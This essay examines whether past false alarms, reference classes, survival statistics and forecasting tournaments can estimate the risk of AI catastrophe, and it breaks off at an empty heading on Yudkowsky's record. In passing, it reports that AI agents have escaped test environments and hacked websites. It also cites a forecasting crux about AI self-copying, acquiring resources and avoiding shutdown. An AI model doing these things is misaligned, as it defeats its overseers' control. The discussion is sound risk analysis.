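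The proportion of all warnings that are false can't be inferred from the 4 in 88, because the researchers started from a list of alleged false alarms and excluded every alarm that regulators ignored. The false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it isn't one of the four because no government restricted the vaccine. A scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. If half of the unsettled cases turn out to be harmless, the number of false positives could rise from four to nearly twenty.

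The same research programme shows how easily a collection can be skewed in the opposite direction. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published fourteen case studies in which people had ignored early warnings, and sometimes "loud and late" ones. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and found none suitable. According to its introduction, a second volume added cases such as lead in petrol and tobacco smoke, along with the study of false positives. These cases show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

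Researchers have also studied moral panics over technology, without calculating how often the fears were justified. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a cycle in which each new medium, from radio to social media, alarms the public and sends researchers back to the same questions. She was explaining why the research makes so little progress, and she didn't tally which fears proved right.

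### Why the remembered record misleads

We tend to remember failed scares as jokes that are often sillier than the original fears. The writer who looked for false alarms about AI also checked Guo's remark that people had thought electricity would end the world, and found nobody who had said so. New Yorkers were frightened in 1889 by the death of a lineman, John Feeks, whose body smouldered in the overhead wires for most of an hour, and they reasonably wanted the wires buried.

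In October 2025 algon33 went further and argued that the people we laugh at for their warnings were often right. For example, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorizing long poems. algon33 thinks most of these changes were worth it, and admits that the people who gave the warnings got many details wrong and often exaggerated. A reader objected that these examples are also cherry-picked, from a much larger body of doom predictions that had no merit.

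The reader is right that the list can't show how often such predictions come true. algon33 also scores them generously, counting a warning that coffee houses would destroy society as correct because coffee houses contributed to some revolutions. A forecast of human extinction can't be partly right in that way. But the list refutes the claim that past warnings were all baseless, and it's a reason to look up what people actually feared before citing them as examples of foolishness.

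Successful warnings can also look like failures. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that a forecast may prompt people to act in ways that make it wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody expects it, and people cut that risk by six percentage points for every ten that a forecaster announces. Announcing 40% lowers the risk to 16%, so the forecast will seem exaggerated, while announcing 16% leaves the risk at about 30%. Only a forecast of 25% will be right, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. A reader of the essay pointed out that an accurate forecast always exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast.

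The essay recommends conditional forecasts, such as a 40% chance if nobody acts and 16% if people respond as they would to a serious warning. Both can be accurate, and officials can compare them to see how much their decisions matter. Christiano's estimate for the fastest possible development is one such forecast.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence. People must have acted because of the warning, and their actions must have been capable of preventing the disaster. The claim is stronger if the harm had already begun, as with the ozone layer, or if places that did nothing suffered more. By these standards, the evidence that warnings prevented a Y2K disaster is mixed, and the evidence that Ehrlich's warnings prevented the disaster he predicted is poor.

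A list of warnings also leaves out harms that nobody warned of. Companies sold CFCs for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland saw the danger. We need to count such cases to judge how informative warnings are, because the rate of false alarms isn't enough. Suppose that people warn of disaster from 20 out of 100 new technologies, and two of those 20 cause one, so that 90% of the warnings are false alarms. If eight of the other 80 also cause disasters, the warnings are worthless, because one technology in ten causes disaster with or without a warning. If none of the other 80 does, the rate of false alarms is still 90%, but the chance of disaster is 10% for a technology that drew a warning, compared with 2% for all 100.

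### Whether failed prophets dig in

Critics sometimes add that prophets of doom won't admit they were wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They had joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the group became more convinced and began seeking converts.

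In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that this account is largely false. The group had been seeking converts well before the date. Afterwards, Martin recanted, and her followers soon gave up and dispersed. One of the psychologists had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the story's climax. Later researchers who studied Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses after failed predictions generally found that enthusiasm or recruiting had declined.

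Kelly thinks scholars overestimated how well such groups survive because the survivors are easier to find. Of five groups that one influential review cited as survivors, two had broken up immediately and another had lost many members. In an online discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reader remarked that Festinger would then be an excellent example of his own theory, since he responded to contrary evidence by promoting the theory harder.

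Some individuals do keep defending their forecasts after they fail. In 2009, for example, Ehrlich wrote that *The Population Bomb* had been too optimistic. But we can't assume that worried AI researchers would react the same way if their predicted dates passed without a catastrophe, and the studies of religious groups suggest that many of their followers would lose interest.

### What an unbiased sample would require

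To count past warnings fairly, a researcher would have to choose her sources before knowing what they contained. She might collect every warning of large-scale harm in certain scientific journals, newspapers and parliamentary records for randomly chosen years. She would also need a random sample of new technologies, including those that nobody warned about, to find the harms that came as a surprise.

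A record of past warnings should include each warning's claim, date, probability and conditions, taken from the original document. People who didn't compile the record should then judge the outcomes, using rules written in advance for prevented harms and for forecasts not yet due. They should count warnings that depend on the same event as roughly one case.

The sample would have to be large, because even if 10 of 100 independent warnings came true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A sample of that size would probably contain only a handful of specialists' forecasts of human extinction. Most of the evidence would come from warnings of smaller disasters, and using it for AI would require an argument that those warnings are comparable to warnings of AI catastrophe.

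## Which past cases are comparable

An insurance company estimating how likely a man of fifty is to live to eighty can look up the survival rate for men, non-smokers, mountaineers or people in his town. He belongs to all of these groups, and their rates differ. This is called the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that it affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, including accounts based on degrees of belief, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency.

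Hájek answers that a probability always depends on how the case is described. The man has one chance of reaching eighty given that he doesn't smoke and another given that he climbs mountains, and neither is simply "his chance". Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because the man still has to decide which number to use when he plans his pension.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If we have data on non-smoking mountaineers, we should use those, since we can't work out their rate from the separate rates for non-smokers and mountaineers. This advice doesn't help much with AI. AI is a technology that may become more capable than people. No past case had both features, so the narrowest class is empty. We have to choose among wider classes that each share only some of AI's features.

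### Five candidate classes

The table lists five such classes. If a class contains no catastrophe, its rate comes from Laplace's rule, which gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without one.

| Class | Record | Rate it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that humanity or civilization will end | None came true | 20% per prediction after three failures, 1% after a hundred |
| New technologies | None ended humanity | 0.1% per technology, if we count 1,000 |
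| Natural threats to humanity | At least 200,000 years of survival | Probably below about 0.1% a century |
| Species living alongside a more capable one | Many extinctions | About 1% a century on average, much more for other kinds of human |
| Economic transformations | Two since our species appeared; it survived both | 25% per transformation |

For predictions, technologies and transformations, the rate depends only on how many cases we count. The rate for economic transformations is as high as 25% because there have been only two, so it isn't evidence that such transformations are dangerous.

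Nobody seems to have published a rate at which new technologies cause catastrophes. Counting every patented device could give a figure close to zero, but most of those devices could never have killed everyone. The technologies that could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps one or two others. None of these three or four has caused a catastrophe on that scale, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% or 17% chance that the next such technology will.

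The rate for species comes from measured extinctions. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues concluded in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (2015) that about one species in ten million died out each year before humans had much influence, and that the rate is now about 1,000 times higher. The current rate is therefore about one species in 10,000 each year, or about 1% a century.

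This average includes beetles and mosses, but our closest relatives did much worse. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, and all of them are now extinct. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, think our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

Worried researchers care most about cases like the replacement of Neanderthals by *Homo sapiens*, because they involve a gap in capability. But people design, train and test AI systems, which Neanderthals never did with *Homo sapiens*. How much that difference protects us depends on how people build and control AI, which is the technical question that critics hoped to avoid by using a base rate.

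The class of economic transformations comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who counted four periods of growth, each faster than the last. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860. The industrial economy at first doubled every 58 years and now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated to a fifth period in which the economy doubles every week or two. His figure is rough, since dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of three to fourteen weeks, but growth at any of these rates would be an enormous change.

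Hanson's pattern is a reason to take such a change seriously, but it gives us little evidence about whether people would survive it. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world, which was a disaster for many hunter-gatherers, though the human population grew.

### The quarrel over the outside view

A LessWrong user called taw wanted to dismiss the idea that AI might improve itself into superintelligence. He classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put their success rate at 0%. Hanson also recommended the outside view, but the four past changes he used for comparison led him to expect another revolution. Yudkowsky replied to both in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

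Yudkowsky called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis" and showed that he could play it too by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Anyone who expected things to go on as before would have been wrong about both of those changes. He added that people could always say afterwards that an event had resembled whichever class fitted the outcome.

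He accepted the experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation. In one, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early finished one day early, and said this was what usually happened.

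A student's next essay is much like the many essays that came before it. Hanson's four changes differ from one another, and from AI, far more than one essay differs from the next. The experiments therefore don't show that we should rely on the historical pattern and ignore arguments about how AI works.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a scale. Outside views use features known to be useful in many cases, while inside views use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how well people had forecast with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

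This was a fair request, because Yudkowsky wanted to use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions, and his failed forecast about nanotechnology had come from the same kind of reasoning. Hanson's choice of reference class is also open to question. When the two argued about aliens, Hanson thought the obvious comparison was earlier contact between societies. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contact. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such cases search for a class that supports what they already believe.

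In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued that people should stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. He had heard the term applied to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys, correcting for bias and rejecting an idea because it sounds weird. He guessed that only 20% of uses involved a reference class. People had called Ajeya Cotra's model both an outside view and an inside view. He worried that people trusted all these methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation.

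Kokotajlo reserves "reference class" for a fairly large set of close matches and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, LeCun's coffee example is an analogy, and Landau-Taylor's eight scares probably are too. Most members of taw's large class are religious prophecies that share little with AI forecasts except the size of the claim. Sempere's discount is a correction for bias, and he chose its size by judgment. Each may still be useful, but none is as well supported as the original method, which has evidence from essays and shopping trips.

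A LessWrong reviewer replied that misuse isn't a good reason to abandon a concept, and that in the reviewer's experience the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse. Another reader kept the terms to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Both readers could follow Kokotajlo's main advice to state which cases you are counting and how similar they are.

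### What our survival shows

Natural threats are the class with the best data. We can't observe how often *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, and any list of asteroids, volcanoes and diseases might miss something. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore used only how long humans have survived, which covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones.

If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

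*P*(survival) = e^(−*μt*)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, and with a risk of 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If we use the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, the 1 in 87,000 bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

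These limits fit other evidence. Estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Hominin species (humans and our extinct close relatives) lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

The method works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. A hunter-gatherer who survived the Ice Age wasn't exposed to nuclear weapons or AI, so her survival isn't evidence about the risk from either. If we apply the same formula to the 81 years since 1945, the one-in-ten standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%. For the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, it rules out only a yearly risk above 44%.

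Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made dangers are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes combined. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but the example shows why a critic can't use the natural rate as a prior for AI without explaining why new technology hasn't raised the risk.

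### The anthropic shadow

One worry about using survival as evidence is that nobody could have observed anything else. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes us underestimate the risk of events that kill all observers.

Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million-year period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in five of the 50 that have one. Survivors would find an eruption in their past in five histories out of 55, or one in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

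Ćirković and colleagues think the impact crater record shows an anthropic shadow, since it contains no very large recent craters. A LessWrong reader replotted the data in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* and found even less sign of a gap than in the original graph.

If this argument were right, it would seriously undermine Shermer's "zero percent". Any survivor who checked past predictions of extinction would find that none had come true, so we could learn nothing about the danger from the zero.

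In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the bias disappears once we use all the evidence. Our long survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. But given that we survived, the number of eruptions we find is evidence that the true rate is higher than that number suggests. These effects cancel out, so we can use the observed rate without adjusting it.

We can check this with eleven periods that contain one eruption, which people survived. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period, the probability of exactly one is about 39%. If the chance is 1 in 2, the probability is about 0.5%. People had a 10% chance of surviving that one eruption in either case, so accounting for survival multiplies both figures by 10% and leaves their ratio unchanged. The evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, just as it would if the eruption could not have killed anyone.

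Thomas adds a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill uses the Earth's history to estimate how often volcanoes erupt there. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died out, so she has no reason to correct for an anthropic shadow. Jack knows the same history. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack, which isn't evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. People who already know the planet's history learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

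One step in Thomas's argument is controversial because, if you began without knowing which person you were, finding out could be evidence about how many people exist, and that number depends on whether disasters happen. Thomas replies that the same reasoning would change the odds of an ordinary coin toss whenever the result affected the future population. He prefers to keep the usual rules of chance and accept whatever they imply about someone who doesn't know who she is.

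Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the anthropic shadow by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, this loosened their limits on the yearly extinction risk by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached this stage would have done so quickly and would have short histories, unlike ours. Our survival would tell us little about the risk only if becoming scientific always took close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

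Thomas thinks they didn't need a correction, because becoming able to study the past is part of the evidence for a low risk. The limit on natural extinction holds with or without the correction. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem differently. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most intelligent species would appear early, before a disaster reached them. We appeared fairly late, which implies that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

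### Disasters that leave survivors

The dispute about the anthropic shadow is mostly about disasters that leave few or no observers. Most smaller disasters would leave plenty of people to record them, so the absence of such disasters from the record is good evidence that they are rare, whether or not Thomas is right.

Counting disasters that people would probably survive, rather than only extinctions, can put a much lower limit on the risk of extinction. Humanity has not gone extinct since 1945, which limits the yearly risk only to about 2.8%. There has been no nuclear war since then either, so the same calculation limits the yearly chance of one to about 2.8%. If one such war in a thousand would end humanity, the yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war is below about 1 in 35,000, which is 1,000 times lower than the first limit.

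The same method could work for AI if smaller disasters are much more common than total ones. Suppose for every AI takeover we should expect a hundred failed attempts that each kill thousands of people. Many years of using powerful AI without such an attempt would then be strong evidence that a takeover is unlikely. If Soares is right that few systems could do great damage without also being able to kill everyone, the absence of smaller disasters would be much weaker evidence.

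So far, AI agents have escaped from test environments and hacked websites, but no rogue AI has killed large numbers of people. This is somewhat reassuring about current systems, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since nobody has run one yet.

### Combining the classes

Someone who can't choose a single class can combine several. Suppose three classes suggest risks of 0.01%, 1% and 10%. These are roughly the century's risk of natural extinction based on the survival of *Homo*, the century's risk for an average species today, and the chance that Laplace's rule gives after eight failed scares. (The last isn't a risk per century, so the three are not strictly comparable.)

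The simple average of the three probabilities is (0.01% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3, or about 3.7%. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 9,999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The cube root of 9,999 × 99 × 9 is about 207, so the combined odds are about 1 to 207, a probability of about 0.5%.

The simple average is correct if exactly one of the classes is the right guide and we think each is equally likely to be it. The geometric mean makes more sense if the three figures are noisy measurements of the same quantity, with errors that are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten.

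The average and the geometric mean also react differently to extreme figures. If we replace 0.01% with one in a billion, the average stays at about 3.7%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.01%. If we replace 10% with 90%, the average rises to 30%, but the geometric mean rises only to 2%. A critic who uses the geometric mean can therefore get almost any low number by including one very safe class, and a pessimist who uses the average can get a high number by including one very dangerous class.

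Both methods also depend on how we divide the classes. Suppose a critic splits the 0.01% class into two classes with that same rate. The average falls to 2.8% and the geometric mean to about 0.2%, even though she has added no evidence. Hanania's calculation had the same problem when he proposed splitting his objections.

A weighted average seems more sensible for rival reference classes, since they are different ideas about what AI resembles. The weights should depend on how well each class fits. A sceptic might give 80% of the weight to a class that implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, 15% to one that implies 1% and 5% to one that implies 10%. Her combined estimate is about 0.66%, and three quarters of it comes from the class she trusts least. To defend a much lower figure, she has to argue that the 10% class is almost certainly wrong. More evidence for her preferred class lowers the estimate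 only if it also counts against the others.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same reasoning applies to a person who relies on one argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a risk, the result is really the risk assuming that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

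*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

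Ord and colleagues' main example was the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write its safety review, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that certain they have made no mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Another study found flaws, mostly rounding and copying errors, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

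An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 95% chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, the argument has about an 86% chance of being sound.

Now take someone who believes that past cases show the risk from AI to be 1 in 10,000. She is 90% sure of this argument and would put the risk at 10% if it failed. Her overall estimate should be

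0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

She must therefore accept a risk estimate about 100 times higher than her original one. Making her argument more precise, so that it implied a risk of one in a million, would hardly change the total. To lower it, she would need more confidence that the argument is sound, or a reason to expect safety even if it isn't.

A sceptic might well reject the 10%, because a bad argument for safety doesn't make AI dangerous. If she would put the risk at only 0.1% without the argument, her total is about 0.02%. The formula shows that a very low estimate depends mainly on the risk she would assign if her argument were wrong, but it doesn't alone show that she should accept 1%. To estimate the risk without the argument, she has to go back to other reference classes or to evidence about AI.

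A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose a forecaster has two arguments for a risk of 1 in 10,000, each with a 10% chance of being unsound, and either would be enough if sound. The chance that both fail is 1%, and her overall risk estimate falls to about 0.1%. If both depend on AI being an ordinary technology, they may fail together, and the second adds little.

The formula affects a confident pessimist in the same way. Suppose he has an argument that makes catastrophe 99.99% certain, is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it weren't. His overall estimate should be 91%. This raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether prevention is still worth trying. To justify an estimate of 99%, he would have to be almost 99% sure that his argument is sound, even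 though it concerns machines that nobody has built.

Moderate estimates change much less. If a researcher is 90% sure of an argument that implies a 10% risk, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, her estimate falls only to 9.1%.

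## Who has forecast AI better

People who can't settle the arguments themselves might prefer to trust whoever has been right about AI so far. Forecasters have predicted how fast AI will improve, how it will misbehave and whether it will end in catastrophe. Many predictions about the speed of progress can now be checked, along with a few about misbehaviour, but the predictions of catastrophe, which are the ones in dispute, can't be checked yet.

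### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have proven records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range forecasts and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

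The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The format may have been partly to blame, as participants recalled hastily written notes and waits of a week or more for a reply. One superforecaster found that many of the others took recent AI progress for the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and couldn't get them to look more closely.

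The makeup of the two groups may also explain some of the gap. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Many of the experts who stayed may therefore have belonged to the community whose estimates Sempere and titotal distrust.

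People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how fragile humanity is, which knowledge of AI wouldn't settle. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every threat, though scoring people on such predictions (reciprocal scoring) can also reward a shared mistake.

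The institute also surveyed the public and found that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events beside the question. An employee of the institute expected the wording to matter less to people who are used to probabilities, which is plausible. But the public's two medians differ by a factor of about 750,000, while the experts and the superforecasters differ only by a factor of eight, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

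### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
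| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four ratios, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That figure assumes the four outcomes were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models improved. If we treat them as one outcome and use the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. A fair figure is somewhere in between.

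The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected more change in general. Climate experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all topics, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple forecast that current trends would continue.

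The group that was more accurate about AI progress also gave the higher estimates of extinction. Among individuals, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. But it pooled every topic, so someone who was right about hydrogen prices and wrong about AI could score as average. The calculation therefore can't show whether those who were right about AI were more worried than the rest.

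If a reader trusts the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, averaging their medians gives her a 1.7% chance of extinction. Trusting the AI experts 2.5 times as much raises her estimate to about 2.3%, and trusting them 65 times as much raises it to 3%. So even if skill at predicting benchmarks carries over completely to predicting extinction, the tournament doesn't justify a large increase. A 65-to-1 win for the superforecasters would have changed her estimate by a larger factor, lowering it to about 0.4%.

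One reader of the tournament's results pointed out that Samotsvety, the group to which Sempere belonged, and the forecasting site Metaculus both had outstanding results in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the forecasters know one another. Still, it shows that the XPT's superforecasters don't represent all good forecasters.

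### Looking for questions that would change minds

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller experiment, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The worried half were all experts in the field, and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

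At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither side had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' answers, learning the result of one such crux would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

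The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than extinction, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with the estimates for 2100. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm but expected the danger to come slowly, so their position depends more on the speed of progress than their estimate for 2100 suggests.

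### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks the same people questions about AI repeatedly over three years. According to *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff.

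In the spring of 2026, the panel was still underestimating the pace of AI progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

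The superforecasters have revised their forecasts the most. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but by 2026 they expected models to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. The panel was more cautious about artificial general intelligence. Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Their median date, assuming that happens, was 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by then.

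That question is about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in an early report, where it presented the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal explained the error and the institute corrected it.

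The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median surveyed expert's probability that AI causes a disaster in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period, depending on how fast AI improves before 2030. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

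| Progress before 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures show roughly how much misjudging the speed of AI progress should change an estimate of the risk. Suppose an expert thought slow progress was 75% likely and rapid progress 25% likely, ignoring anything in between. Her estimate for 2100 would be 4%, and it would rise to 8% if the past year led her to reverse those odds. By the panel's reasoning, someone who badly underestimated AI progress should perhaps double her estimate.

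The experts don't seem gloomy about technology in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, experts somewhat closer, and the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the LEAP panel had expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September.

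Forecasts about mathematical research were even less accurate. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress, and Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

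Marcus's mistake is a good reason to doubt him the next time he says AI is far from gaining some ability. It is weaker evidence against his claim that AI won't kill all humans, except where that claim depends on AI staying weak.

Enthusiasts have also made forecasts that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one of those, an olympiad gold medal for AI, had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic missed his date for AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI missed his for AI agents joining the workforce. The site picks the most prominent forecasts, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe enthusiasts in general, but Hinton's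 miss is relevant to how far we should trust his dates for superintelligence.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. He also credits most forecasters with correctly predicting that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. The sceptics have therefore predicted the timing of AI's economic effects rather well, despite predicting its capabilities badly.

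### Yudkowsky's record

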